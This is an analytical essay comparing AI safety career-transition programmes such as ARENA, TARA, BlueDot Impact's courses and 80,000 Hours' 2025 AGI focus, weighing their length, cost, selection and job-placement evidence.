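By 2025, High Impact Professionals had learned that most of the career changes it hopes for happen in the months after its courses. It doesn't ask participants to resign in the first week, and it encourages things they can do immediately, such as pledging to give money to charity. It attributes only about 10% of its impact to new pledges, but they give participants something to achieve while they look for work.

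From the second week, participants hold what High Impact Professionals calls mastermind sessions. One person describes her background and her main obstacle to changing career, and the others suggest what she could do about it. An engineer worried about a pay cut might hear from someone who has negotiated one. High Impact Professionals also gives participants short biographies of one another and reminds them each week to arrange a private conversation. This gives people who work all day an easy way to make contacts outside their own profession.

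After the first week, participants most often comment on how capable the others are. High Impact Professionals selects people carefully because it suspects that the strongest would leave if it admitted weaker applicants, since experienced professionals are drawn to capable peers. It also lets participants choose extras such as individual advice and help finding volunteer work, since they don't all want the same support. The theory about weaker applicants is plausible, but it comes from experience running the courses rather than an experiment comparing more and less selective groups. Strict selection could also turn away people who most need help explaining how their experience applies to a new field.

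A person can use several of these services before finding a job. The bootcamp's partners include 80,000 Hours, Successif and High Impact Professionals, and its graduates can get pre-approved access to advice from partner organisations. If an engineer attends the bootcamp, speaks to an adviser and appears on a headhunter's list before being hired, staff at all three programmes may reasonably think they helped. Adding the programmes' placements together would count that one hire three times.

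## Technical training for working engineers

Headhunters and four-day career bootcamps can help engineers find vacancies in AI safety, but those engineers may still need training to do the work. Competent software engineers can already write reliable code, find bugs and work in a shared codebase, but to run experiments on AI models they also have to learn to build and train neural networks, usually in PyTorch, a Python library. Machine-learning engineers can already do that but may never have used the methods of safety research.

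The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a full-time course in London, teaches three of those methods. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its actions, and AI companies use it to make language models respond in ways people prefer. Evaluations are tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour in models, and running them was the first job of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce.

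### Five weeks in London

In early 2024 the ARENA course lasted four weeks and had 11 participants. That September ARENA added a week on evaluations and took 33 people, even though recruiters wanted people sooner. The table shows the programme for 25 May to 26 June 2026, with participants' average estimates of how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| Week | Subject | Example of the work | Time to learn alone |
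|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural networks | Train networks in PyTorch | 2.6 weeks |
| 2 | Transformers and interpretability | Build a small language model and find the parts that perform a task | 2.4 weeks |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | Train agents, then a language model, with rewards | 3.3 weeks |
| 4 | Evaluations | Design tests and run them on AI agents | 1.3 weeks |
| 5 | Project | Carry out a short research project and plan a career | – |

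Most days start with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises in pairs, and teaching assistants help anyone who gets stuck. The course takes place in a shared office where many AI safety researchers work, so participants also meet possible colleagues at lunch.

Participants estimated that four weeks of teaching replaced 9.6 weeks of private study, but these are guesses, since they didn't try learning the material that way. One participant told ARENA that the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all, rather than learning faster. An engineer who studies after work may need that structure and motivation more than the lectures, since the exercises are free online.

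Even selected participants struggled with the pace. Around ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, most often for feeling rushed, and some participants finished only about half of the interpretability material. In the evaluations week, some wanted clearer guidance on what makes a test strong, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. Five weeks therefore seems long enough to teach a good programmer to use the tools but probably too short to teach her which experiments are worth running, so she would be better prepared to carry out someone else's project than to lead her own.

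Engineers also have to keep learning, because techniques in this field can become obsolete within months. For the 2026 course, ARENA added material on AI control, the practice of keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. Participants still asked for more on AI control and for lessons on programming with AI agents.

### Who gets a place

Applicants to ARENA take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA looks for technical ability and for people likely to work on safety rather than on AI in general. For the summer 2026 course, 571 people applied and 27 started. ARENA chose 35 people according to the body of its report and 30 according to the summary, but only 35 matches the 27 who started plus the eight who couldn't come.

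| Course | Applicants | Participants | Experienced software engineers | Had or were doing a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 10 (over 4 years) | 4 |
| April 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 5 (over 1 year) | 11 |
| September 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 6 (over 1 year) | 7 |
| January 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 7 (at least 1 year) | 7 |
| May 2026 | 571 | 26 finished | 4 (over 1 year) | 12 |

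In spring 2025 ARENA chose more experienced people on average because they could contribute "in the very near future", but the number of experienced engineers fell. Many of those chosen had research experience, and eight already worked on alignment. ARENA hadn't meant to take fewer software engineers. It suggested that the change came from favouring applicants who could show substantial engagement with AI safety, which would be harder for an engineer at a bank than for a doctoral student who had read the field's papers for years.

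ARENA's advertising probably had a similar effect. It advertises mostly on the 80,000 Hours job board, in AI safety channels and through its own mailing list, because it wants people who already know something about the field.

In September 2025 ARENA admitted four undergraduates after noticing that undergraduates were doing exceptionally well in selection. Participants that autumn ranged in age from 18 to 53, and both the youngest and the oldest were satisfied with what they had achieved. In January 2026 ARENA described a large proportion of its participants as mid-career software engineers, but only seven of the 29 had at least a year's experience in the job, and the vast majority were between their mid-twenties and early thirties. When the summer course began, only one participant was working as a software engineer.

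### Learning on Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches part of the same curriculum to people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for a full-time course abroad. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays, from 1 March to 31 May 2025. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, each session ran from 9:30 to 5:00 and began with an hour's lecture. Participants then programmed in pairs, with help from a remote teaching assistant.

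Each Saturday covered roughly one day of the ARENA course. The whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that rate, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning and used the last three weeks for projects. Several participants said they had wanted reinforcement learning included.

Selection was much lighter than in London. TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants from their written applications, without a coding test or interviews. Participants changed partners every week. The organisers expected the mix of experience to help them learn, but some participants felt that uneven pairs held them back. For later courses, the organisers considered adding a coding test and interviews to judge applicants' ability and commitment.

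Nineteen of the 21 participants (90%) finished, meaning they attended at least ten of the 14 sessions and completed a project. Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got back 165 at the end. The deposit may have helped, but someone who had lost interest is unlikely to have given up ten Saturdays for that money.

The course grew quickly. Kyriacos (2026), in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, reported that the round beginning in March 2026 had about 75 accepted participants in six cities, including Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. The organisers were considering 12 cities for the next round, including Bangalore, Delhi and Hong Kong. Engineers in these cities could take the course without a visa or a flight.

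ML4Good offers a third format, a residential camp that lasts a week or two. An engineer could attend on ordinary annual leave, although she would have to be away from home. If each day were as long as a TARA Saturday, a ten-day camp would give her 75 hours of training, half as much as the compulsory part of ARENA. That is enough to practise the basics and find out whether she likes the work.

### Full time or part time

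The next table compares the two longer courses for the engineer in the household example, who takes home $9,000 a month. It assumes that a day at ARENA is as long as a TARA Saturday. ARENA's lower figures leave out the optional first week.

| | ARENA, summer 2026 | TARA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4–5 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Hours of training | 150–188 | About 143 |
| From opening applications to finishing | 17 weeks | About 21 weeks |
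| Working days missed | 20–25 | None |
| Take-home pay lost on unpaid leave | $8,300–$10,400 | None |
| Participants who finished | 26 of 27 | 19 of 21 |

TARA's total is 105 hours on Saturdays plus about 38 hours of private study, based on participants' average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside class before the projects began. ARENA's total may be too low because participants may work longer days than the table assumes. In 2023, ARENA aimed to give people at least 240 hours.

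ARENA's course is nine weeks shorter than TARA's, but its participants finish only about four weeks sooner after applications open, because the coding test, interviews and six weeks' notice take up much of the difference. The engineer in the earlier comparison with a student had six months to become useful. Either course would fit, leaving her about nine weeks to find a job after ARENA or five after TARA. She could also apply for jobs during the TARA course while still earning her salary.

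The shortest course can be the hardest for an experienced professional to attend. ARENA pays for travel and accommodation, but it confirmed in a reply to a reader of its 2024 report that it gave participants no stipend. An engineer with four weeks' paid holiday could attend the compulsory part without losing pay, but she would have no holiday left to spend with her family. If she wanted to stay longer and her employer refused, she would have to resign and go without a salary until she found another job. A parent may be unable to spend a month in London even with paid leave.

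ARENA participants in 2024 complained that they had too little notice to arrange five weeks' leave easily. ARENA has since given participants about six weeks' notice. Even so, nine of the 34 people it chose for January 2026 and eight of the 35 it chose for that summer couldn't come because of what it called personal circumstances. They had all passed a coding test and an interview to get a place, and others with the same difficulties probably never applied.

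But the format can't explain the whole decline in experienced engineers. The course was already five weeks long in 2024, and notice was shortest that year, yet ten participants had more than four years' experience. Stronger competition from researchers and ARENA's preference for people who know the field probably mattered more.

TARA participants don't need to take leave, but 14 Saturdays is a lot to ask of a parent. Of the participants, 37% thought the length was about right, 37% a little too long and 26% a little too short. The first cohort included full-time software engineers, students and academic researchers. TARA's design suggests whom it hoped to reach, but it's less clear whom it did reach, because TARA didn't report how many participants had children or long careers.

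Part-time training costs funders much less. Another reader of ARENA's 2024 report pointed to a grant of £245,895 for that course, or about £7,500 a person if it covered the full cost. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a further £817,200, or about £9,700 a person if it paid for three courses of 28. TARA spent 899 Australian dollars (about £430) a person, but it had free venues and volunteers, and warned that the cost would otherwise be much higher. It guessed that its model was 5 to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships.

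### Skills, satisfaction and jobs

ARENA tests people's programming before they arrive, but its reports include no test at the end, only participants' ratings of themselves. In summer 2026, average confidence in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, and in reinforcement learning from 3.0 to 6.0. The increases were larger for specific tasks, such as building one standard kind of reinforcement-learning agent, where confidence rose from 3.3 to 7.9.

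Participants almost certainly learned something, since they spent weeks building these systems, but their self-ratings are a poor measure of how much. Some participants in ARENA's autumn 2025 course said that learning more made them more aware of what they hadn't known at the start, so the ratings understated their progress. The summer 2026 group rated itself lower at the start than the previous group had, although it came from a larger pool of applicants and had more doctorates. ARENA thought the newer group was probably just more aware of the gaps in its knowledge.

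Completed projects are better evidence of skill. TARA participants' projects included writing tests for language models and improving an interpretability tool. One participant was turning a project into a paper on removing knowledge of biological weapons from models. Employers can inspect such work, but neither course reported independent grades for it.

Satisfaction was high at both courses. ARENA's participants rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 in January 2026 and 8.8 that summer, when they had hot bedrooms and a 40-minute commute. TARA's participants rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.43. Accommodation can change such ratings without affecting participants' research ability.

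Both groups also left with stronger intentions to work in AI safety. At ARENA in summer 2026, average confidence that AI safety was the right field rose from 7.4 to 8.7. At TARA, 15 of the 19 who finished were more motivated to pursue a career in the field, and one was less motivated because the material was so difficult. Trying the work before resigning may have spared that person a bad career move.

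The employment figures are weak evidence that the course helped people get hired. Six people had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the summer 2026 course ended, but all six had their offers before it started. Eight had jobs lined up after the spring 2025 course, and ARENA acknowledged that most of them had also arrived with offers. The training may still have made these people better at their jobs. The January 2026 group, which enjoyed the course most, reported no confirmed full-time jobs, though four people were in hiring processes.

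Two more people in summer 2026 had entered hiring processes as a direct result of being at the course. ARENA counted them as counterfactual placements, but neither had yet been offered a job. ARENA alumni have found work in the field. Liza Tennant took the spring 2025 course and was a researcher at Google DeepMind by that autumn, when she returned as a guest speaker. In its call for applicants for October 2026, ARENA also mentions alumni who are engineers at the AI Security Institute and others who went on to mentored research fellowships, but it doesn't give numbers for either group.

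TARA followed its participants for longer. Soon after the first course, three had found part-time AI safety roles through their projects, and a fourth had joined a research programme. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* later reported that nine of 15 graduates from 2025 had found a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. If all 15 belonged to the first cohort of 19, the share for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 47% to 68%, depending on what happened to the other four. The figure also combines fellowships with jobs, so some of the nine may still have been in training.

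Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of them needed the course. If 40% of similar people would have found a role anyway, about three of the 15 found one because of TARA; if 60% would have, none did. The results also don't show whether full-time or part-time training works better, because the two courses chose different people and measured their careers at different times.

ARENA could make a rough comparison between its participants and the people it accepted who then couldn't attend. Both groups passed the same tests, but whatever kept some people away might also affect their careers. Allocating a few places by lottery among borderline applicants would give a clearer answer, and with 571 applicants, ARENA would have plenty to include.

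## Introductory courses shrink from months to days

ARENA favours applicants who have already engaged with AI safety, so a bank engineer who is new to the field is at a disadvantage. She could catch up by taking an introductory course. Until late 2024, BlueDot's alignment course took three months, and she might have waited another three for it to begin. In December 2024, BlueDot started running five-day courses.

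### The twelve-week course

BlueDot's course grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course that student groups at Harvard and MIT had adapted in 2022. According to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the February to April 2023 version had eight weeks of reading and discussion plus a four-week project, at about four hours a week. By autumn 2024 it took about five hours a week. In BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Course*, a typical week had two to three hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour video call, in which an expert led about six participants through activities.

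Reynolds lists the early version's topics in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. One week dealt partly with reward misspecification, where developers reward an AI system for something other than what they want. Two weeks covered scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems on work that people can't easily judge. Other weeks covered interpretability and governance. Like the student groups' programme, the course gave people context rather than technical skills.

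In its report on 2023, BlueDot Impact defended running all its courses part-time, at about five hours a week for two to three months, because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to have demanding jobs already. An engineer could do the reading in the evening and join a group that met at the weekend, without taking leave. BlueDot was therefore trying to reach people with established careers well before it shortened its courses.

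But she had to keep it up for three months. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth discussion of that summer's course and 50% completed a project. In the March 2024 course, 71% stayed to the end of the discussions and 36% completed a project. Judges rated 56% of the June projects as high-quality, up from 42%, so 28% of June participants produced a high-quality project, compared with 15% in March. Some of that improvement may be due to the judges, because BlueDot advertised for them for the first time in June, having previously relied on staff, facilitators and contacts.

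Jones thought attendance had probably fallen because the June course had an extra session and ran a week longer, but he acknowledged that he couldn't know what attendance would have been otherwise. A drop of four percentage points is weak evidence that length drives people away. Design seems to matter at least as much, since project completion rose from 17% in February 2023 to 50% in June 2024 while the course stayed about as long. Jones thought BlueDot had helped by keeping people in the same groups, giving them templates and asking them to set goals.

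He judged the course best at conveying context. Most participants BlueDot interviewed could remember the gist of the main techniques. He rated it only okay at developing critical thinking, clear writing and the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, skills that hiring managers often found lacking in applicants. An experienced engineer or policy adviser may already have those skills and need only the context, which a shorter course might supply. BlueDot had considered admitting only people already strong in those skills, but Jones said relatively few applicants would qualify.

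### From twelve weeks to five days

BlueDot Impact ran its first five-day course from 2 to 6 December 2024, with 20 places. It advertised the course as three hours a day in *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, but the timetable in its *Intro to Transformative AI* adds up to 18.5 hours, with two hours of preparation and a 90-minute discussion each day and a one-hour icebreaker on the Monday. Participants needed no technical background and didn't have to do a project. BlueDot Impact later offered the course again, with 20 places each time.

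A second five-day course, on alignment, ran from 9 to 13 December. In *Fast-track your path to technical AI safety research*, Dewi (2024) invited people with machine-learning skills to apply and warned that BlueDot was experimenting with the format and might not repeat it. BlueDot did repeat it, and BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track* lists eight weekly rounds in January and February 2025, the last of which began on 24 February. BlueDot offered 20 places in each round, or 160 in total.

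BlueDot Impact also created the *AI Governance Fast-Track* and, for economists, the *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track*. Both probably date from early 2025, though their listings are undated. In March 2025 it scheduled four rounds of its *Writing Intensive*, a five-day course in which people who had taken another BlueDot course wrote and published an article.

The shortest format was BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI Course*, a free two-hour introduction that anyone could take alone. In 2025 BlueDot made it the first level of a new set of courses, which it planned to start launching late that year. The next level included *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course that can be taken over either five days or five weeks.

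The table compares these courses with the twelve-week one. A dash means that BlueDot's description gives no figure.

| Course | First dates | Hours | Spread over | Project | Places | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Course, 2024 version | March and June 2024 | About 60 | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | – | People with technical backgrounds, research managers, students |
| Intro to Transformative AI | 2–6 December 2024 | About 15 | 5 days | None | 20 | Newcomers from any field |
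| AI Alignment Fast-Track | 9–13 December 2024 | About 15 | 5 days | None | 20 a round | People who know some machine learning |
| AI Governance Fast-Track | Probably early 2025 | – | 5 days | – | 20 a round | People interested in AI policy |
| Economics Fast-Track | Probably early 2025 | – | 5 days | – | – | Economists |
| Writing Intensive | 3–7 March 2025 | About 15 | 5 days | A published article | – | People who had taken a BlueDot course |
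| The Future of AI | By 2025 | 2 | Own pace | None | No limit | Everyone |
| AGI Strategy | Planned for late 2025 | 25 | 5 days or 5 weeks | None | – | Experts changing direction, people entering AI safety jobs, committed newcomers |

The audiences for the earlier and later courses overlapped a good deal. BlueDot intended the twelve-week course partly for machine-learning specialists who wanted to change direction, and it still welcomed students and newcomers to its later courses. Only the economics course required an established specialism, and it was also open to graduate students in economics.

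### Fewer hours, or the same hours in fewer days

BlueDot shortened its courses in two ways. The alignment fast-track took a quarter of the advertised hours of the twelve-week course, so its participants covered less. AGI Strategy has the same content at either pace, and people who take it in five days cover a week's worth of the slower version each day.

BlueDot's largest cut to the alignment course was the four-week project, on which participants had spent about 20 hours. It also reduced the number of discussions from eight to five and shortened each by half an hour. It moved basic material on how AI systems work into the introductory course, and expected fast-track applicants to have taken that course or to know the equivalent.

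In September 2024, BlueDot proposed moving the first two or three of the course's eight sessions into a separate introduction and dropping the one on governance, which would have left four or five. The fast-track had five, so it may have left out those same sessions. This is a guess, because BlueDot described the new curriculum only as an adapted version of the old one.

Going by the daily timetables, someone who took both the introduction and the fast-track would have spent about 36 hours on reading and discussion, similar to the 32 to 40 hours that the old twelve-week course took over its eight weeks of discussion. The Writing Intensive added 17.5 hours and a finished article. A person could therefore have done nearly the equivalent of the old course in three separate weeks, though an article is a poor substitute for a software project for someone who wants an engineering job.

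It isn't clear whether the shorter courses saved BlueDot money. BlueDot gave the same cost, roughly £600 a participant, for the twelve-week course and for each 15-hour course whose costs it described. These figures are unlikely to all be accurate, since three short courses would then have cost about £1,800 a person to replace one that cost £600. BlueDot may have copied the estimate from one description to the next.

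### Why BlueDot wanted shorter courses

Adam Jones, who also wrote the review of the June course, gave BlueDot's clearest explanation of the change in *Modular AI safety courses proposal*. BlueDot Impact's *Blog* dates the proposal to 16 September 2024, almost three months before the first five-day course. At that time, BlueDot's alignment and governance courses each began with about four weeks of introduction, continued with four weeks on the main subject and ended with a project. The two courses shared almost two-thirds of their content, and people who took both complained of repetition.

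Jones also thought BlueDot was losing people before they started. Someone who had just become interested might wait up to three months for the next course, by which time the excitement had faded. Only about half of the people who reached the application form from a LinkedIn advertisement applied. Other organisers had found that one long course attracted fewer people than two shorter ones. Illness or a crisis at work was also more likely to interrupt a longer course, and participants who had to postpone faced another long wait.

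Losing these people was expensive. For its June 2024 course, BlueDot spent about £76 on LinkedIn advertising per application and £228 per accepted applicant. On Blind, a discussion site for tech workers, each application cost £805. These costs gave BlueDot good reason not to make working engineers wait three months.

None of these reasons depends on when AGI arrives. They would apply equally to a course on accounting.

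The five-day courses probably grew out of this proposal, but BlueDot didn't say so. Jones called it "a proposal, not a plan", and he described a slower format, in which people would start an introduction whenever they liked and study alone, then take a core course of about four weeks. The only week-long format he suggested was for writing, and BlueDot introduced it the following March.

BlueDot expected very capable AI fairly soon. Jones (2024) wrote on 4 December, in *Why we run our AI safety courses*, that radically transformative AI was a realistic possibility within ten years. BlueDot advertised the five-day introduction by saying that AI was evolving fast and that the need for capable people was growing with it. BlueDot gave its expectations about AI as a reason for running courses at all, and did not connect them to a course's length. It is still reasonable to infer that urgency made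 an intensive course more appealing to both BlueDot and its applicants.

BlueDot Impact's best-known statement about the pace of AI concerned its decision to broaden its training, rather than to shorten its courses. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that did better on tests of coding, mathematics and general reasoning than even experts had expected. BlueDot wrote in 2025 that o3 had shown that the pace of progress had shifted. It decided that its courses weren't comprehensive enough, interviewed more than 50 experts and planned training for a much wider range of people, from treaty negotiators to cybersecurity specialists.

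Applications for the first five-day course closed on 28 November, before OpenAI announced o3, so o3 can't be the reason BlueDot started shortening its courses. After the announcement, BlueDot moved towards longer courses. AGI Strategy, its new recommended starting point, takes ten hours longer than the five-day introduction did.

### What the saved time is worth

An engineer who applied for the twelve-week course just after a deadline could have waited about 13 weeks for the next one and finished almost six months after applying. That is as long as the total readiness time assumed for the engineer in the earlier comparison with a student. For the weekly fast-tracks, applications closed on Thursday, BlueDot decided by Friday and the course began on Monday. Someone who had just missed a deadline could finish two weeks later, or three if she needed the introduction first.

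If the course was the only thing delaying her, saving 23 weeks would give her 0.44 more useful years, less than 5% of the 9.5 she could expect on the early forecast in that comparison. Taking the five-day version of AGI Strategy instead of the longer one saves only four weeks. That is under 1% of the 9.5 years, and about 2% of the 3.5 useful years she would have if AI arrived in four years.

Small differences in how many people complete the course and find work therefore outweigh the time saved. If 25% of the people who took the five-day version went on to useful jobs, the five-week version would need only 25.3% to be the better choice. By the same reasoning, BlueDot's concerns about lost applicants and dropouts were a stronger argument for short courses than speed was.

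It is unclear which version keeps more people. A weekly course leaves more time for something to interrupt attendance, but someone who misses a session has several days to catch up. In a five-day course, the next discussion is the following day. BlueDot also made the fast-track certificate harder to earn in one respect, by requiring participants to attend all five discussions. Those in the twelve-week course could miss two of eight.

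Most people could fit the 15-hour courses around a full-time job, as BlueDot thought, but three and a half hours of study after eight hours of work makes for a hard week, especially for a parent. The intensive version of AGI Strategy takes five hours a day, which is too much to add to a normal job, and BlueDot recommends it to people who can clear a week. To take it, the engineer in the household example would have to use five days of holiday or give up about $2,100 in take-home pay. In 2023 BlueDot argued that the people it wanted already had demanding jobs, which is a reason to prefer the five-week version.

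Attendance figures for the short courses would help to settle this, but BlueDot's course descriptions don't include any. A five-day course with 20 participants would do better than the June 2024 course if at least 14 were still there on Friday. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because people who choose an intensive week may be unusually committed. AGI Strategy has the same content at both paces, so BlueDot could learn more by randomly assigning a pace to applicants who are happy with either.

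### What people remember later

Psychologists have long known that people remember more when they spread out their study. In one of the larger experiments, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues (2008) taught more than 1,350 people some facts, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. The best gap depended on when the test came. For a test a week after the review, it was about 20 to 40% of that week, or one and a half to three days. For a test after a year, it was 5 to 10% of the year, or roughly two and a half to five weeks.

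The first and last discussions in AGI Strategy are four days apart in the intensive version and 28 days apart in the part-time version. If the last discussion returns to an idea from the first, the intensive spacing is about right for someone who will need the idea in a job interview the following week. The part-time spacing suits someone who will need it a year later, when choosing a research project or advising a minister.

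The experiment doesn't show how large the difference would be for these courses. Cepeda and colleagues tested people on facts, whereas BlueDot mostly wants people to understand arguments and form opinions about them. Spacing also helps only when people return to the same material, and much of an introductory course covers new topics. A participant gains little from a week's gap between a session on evaluations and a session on treaties unless the second makes her think about the first.

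People who take a fast course can make up for some of what they lose by returning to the material later. An engineer who takes the five-day version could spend an hour three weeks later writing down the main arguments from memory, then checking what she missed. Someone who took BlueDot's introduction in December 2024 and the alignment fast-track in late January would have come back to some of the same ideas after more than a month. Someone who starts a job in AI safety soon after the course will use what she learned almost every day.

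A week also leaves little time to change one's mind. Someone who hears on Monday that AI might threaten humanity's survival may not have discussed it with anyone outside the course by Friday, when she is choosing how to change her career. Over five weeks, she can put the arguments to a sceptical colleague and bring the objections to the next discussion. The extra time probably matters more for someone about to give up a good salary than for someone who only wants to understand the subject.

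### How many graduates find jobs

BlueDot Impact's most detailed evidence on jobs concerns the old format. *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers all 342 people BlueDot accepted onto that year's course. From their application forms, BlueDot judged that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. About two years later, it searched LinkedIn profiles and personal websites, surveyed the alumni, and found 123 working on AI safety roughly full time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is closer to 36%.

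BlueDot claimed only part of the credit for this large increase. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good jobs sooner. The other 20, who make up 6% of everyone accepted, had other plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them wouldn't have entered AI safety without the course.

The course cost about £440 a student, or some £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 for each of the 20. That is similar to the headhunter's pay per placement estimated earlier. BlueDot estimated the number 20 from its reading of application forms and survey answers, and people who had made no plans in 2022 might have come across AI safety anyway after ChatGPT appeared that November. But BlueDot counted everyone it had accepted, including those who dropped out, so its percentages are more cautious than if it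 had counted only graduates.

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact advertised that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months of completing a course. It didn't explain how it counted these graduates or what made a role impactful.

The claim is difficult to reconcile with BlueDot's other figures. BlueDot had more than 10,000 alumni by then, and a quarter of them would be over 2,500 people. Yet BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* puts the number of people it has trained who now work on making AI go well in the hundreds. It also estimates that only a few thousand people in the world do such work, so 2,500 graduates would make up much of the field. In 2025 BlueDot had reported that about 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained were in high-impact jobs. That is 20%, but the figure had no time limit, included biosecurity and may have included people who had their jobs before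 they took a course.

The 25% could still be accurate if BlueDot surveyed only one recent, carefully selected set of graduates, or left out people who took a course less than six months ago. BlueDot may also count jobs in biosecurity or general technology policy, or moves from one AI safety organisation to another. Any of these would make the number less useful to an engineer wondering whether the course will get her into the field.

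Even if the 25% figure is accurate, it would include people who would have found their jobs without the course. In the 2022 group, BlueDot credited the course with bringing in 20 of the 105 people who entered the field, or 19%. If the same share applied now, about 5% of graduates would have entered the field because of the course. The true share could be higher, since there are more jobs than in 2022 and BlueDot now introduces promising participants to employers. It could also be lower, because many more people now hear about AI safety from other sources.

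BlueDot did not publish separate job figures for five-day and part-time participants with these claims, so applicants cannot use the 25% figure to choose between the two formats.

### What people could take in late 2026

BlueDot's main online courses in November 2026 were AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. Participants could finish any of them in one intensive week or spread the same hours over several. Beginners could start with a free 90-minute course. BlueDot also ran in-person programmes for people who had already decided to work on AI safety.

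Technical AI Safety is the closest successor to the twelve-week alignment course. It takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, and BlueDot aims it at researchers, industry engineers, and students and recent graduates from top universities. It covers interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and AI control. In 2024 Jones had considered dropping control from the alignment course because good resources were scarce and people could learn it later.

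The project has become a course of its own. In July 2026, BlueDot Impact described a 30-hour "sprint" in which software engineers and early researchers make a technical contribution with weekly advice from an expert. Some participants in 2024 had complained that 20 hours was too short for a substantial project and that they needed more technical help, so the sprint is an improvement for those who take it. Fewer people may take it now that it requires a separate application, a risk Jones had raised in his proposal.

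BlueDot's individual courses have become much shorter, but the full route for a technical person has become longer. An engineer who takes AGI Strategy first, as BlueDot strongly recommends, and then Technical AI Safety and the project sprint will spend 85 hours in total, compared with about 60 for the 2024 course.

Other providers have mostly kept to weekly meetings. The introductory course run by MAIA, the MIT student group, still lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2026, according to the group's *AI Safety Fundamentals*. MAIA made the course easier by assigning no work outside the meetings. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* also has weekly sessions, and participants must submit a project to earn a certificate.

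Lens Academy, another online provider, spreads an introduction over six weeks. In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant who was moving into AI safety says that after each reading, participants wrote down what they could remember before looking at the text again, then noted what they doubted or found confusing. Each had a partner who checked every week that they had done the reading. The participant began to read more carefully because the recall exercise was coming. This is one enthusiastic account, but the exercises use the weekly gaps in a way that a five-day course can't.

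Like ML4Good's camps and the Centre for Effective Altruism's bootcamp, EA Estonia's introductory course was short. *Running a weekend-long introductory course* describes a two-day introduction to effective altruism, with no homework, that drew on similar trials in Finland and Norway. The organisers wanted to find out whether a short course could still lead people to stay involved.

People who teach BlueDot's material locally can choose their own pace, and at least two groups chose the slower one. One group runs AGI Strategy in person and asks applicants to commit to five hours a week for five weeks, according to its *Course Intake Form*. *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* adapts the course for officials such as municipal planners and heads of economic development, the kind of experienced professionals BlueDot had in mind when it defended part-time study in 2023. Its organisers kept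 the five weeks but cut the hours, with two hours of preparation for each 90-minute session.

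## 80,000 Hours narrows its focus to AGI in March 2025

On 20 March 2025, about three and a half months after BlueDot's first five-day course, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI. It would still give career advice, but its new work would aim to help people make the transition to a world with AGI go well. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the organisation and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, gave three reasons for the change.

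80,000 Hours thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought people could still influence how that happened, because the laws and norms for AGI weren't yet in place. Finally, it believed it could help more people act during that period.

Bowerman and his colleagues called the date "plausible", which doesn't specify a probability, and they didn't try to defend it in full. They pointed to the combined forecast on Metaculus, Epoch AI's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI models, the views of people inside AI companies, and the research group Convergence Analysis's review of the arguments. Company insiders see unreleased models before anyone else, but their employers benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The review's author was about to join 80,000 Hours.

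The second reason depends less on when AGI arrives. Governments could settle the main laws on AI by 2030 even if AGI took until 2040, so someone with long timelines could still want people to work on those laws soon. Many critics disputed the third reason, or at least the conclusion 80,000 Hours drew from it. They accepted that AI was important but thought the organization did more good as a general adviser.

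### Four goals for 2025

80,000 Hours' four goals for the year were to understand the largest risks from AI better, explain why and how people could help, connect its users with useful jobs, and work faster. To connect users with jobs, it planned to expand headhunting, approach people who seemed promising for particular jobs, and draw more attention to the best vacancies on its job board. To work faster, it planned to automate more of its work and hire more staff, especially people to produce articles, podcasts and videos.

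The effect varied between programmes, partly because some could cover several causes more cheaply than others.

| Part of 80,000 Hours | Before the announcement | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Covered many problems | Almost no new articles unless they would help AGI go well |
| Podcast | Covered many subjects | A much higher bar for episodes unrelated to AGI |
| Job board | Listed jobs in many causes | A higher bar for jobs outside AI, more attention to important AI jobs |
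| Advising | Already gave priority to people interested in AI risk | More outreach to people suited to particular jobs |
| Research on careers outside AI | Part of its normal work | Little or none |

80,000 Hours said it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first. A writer who spends a month on malaria can't spend that month on AI. A job board doesn't have this constraint, because it can list a post at a malaria charity without leaving out one at an AI laboratory.

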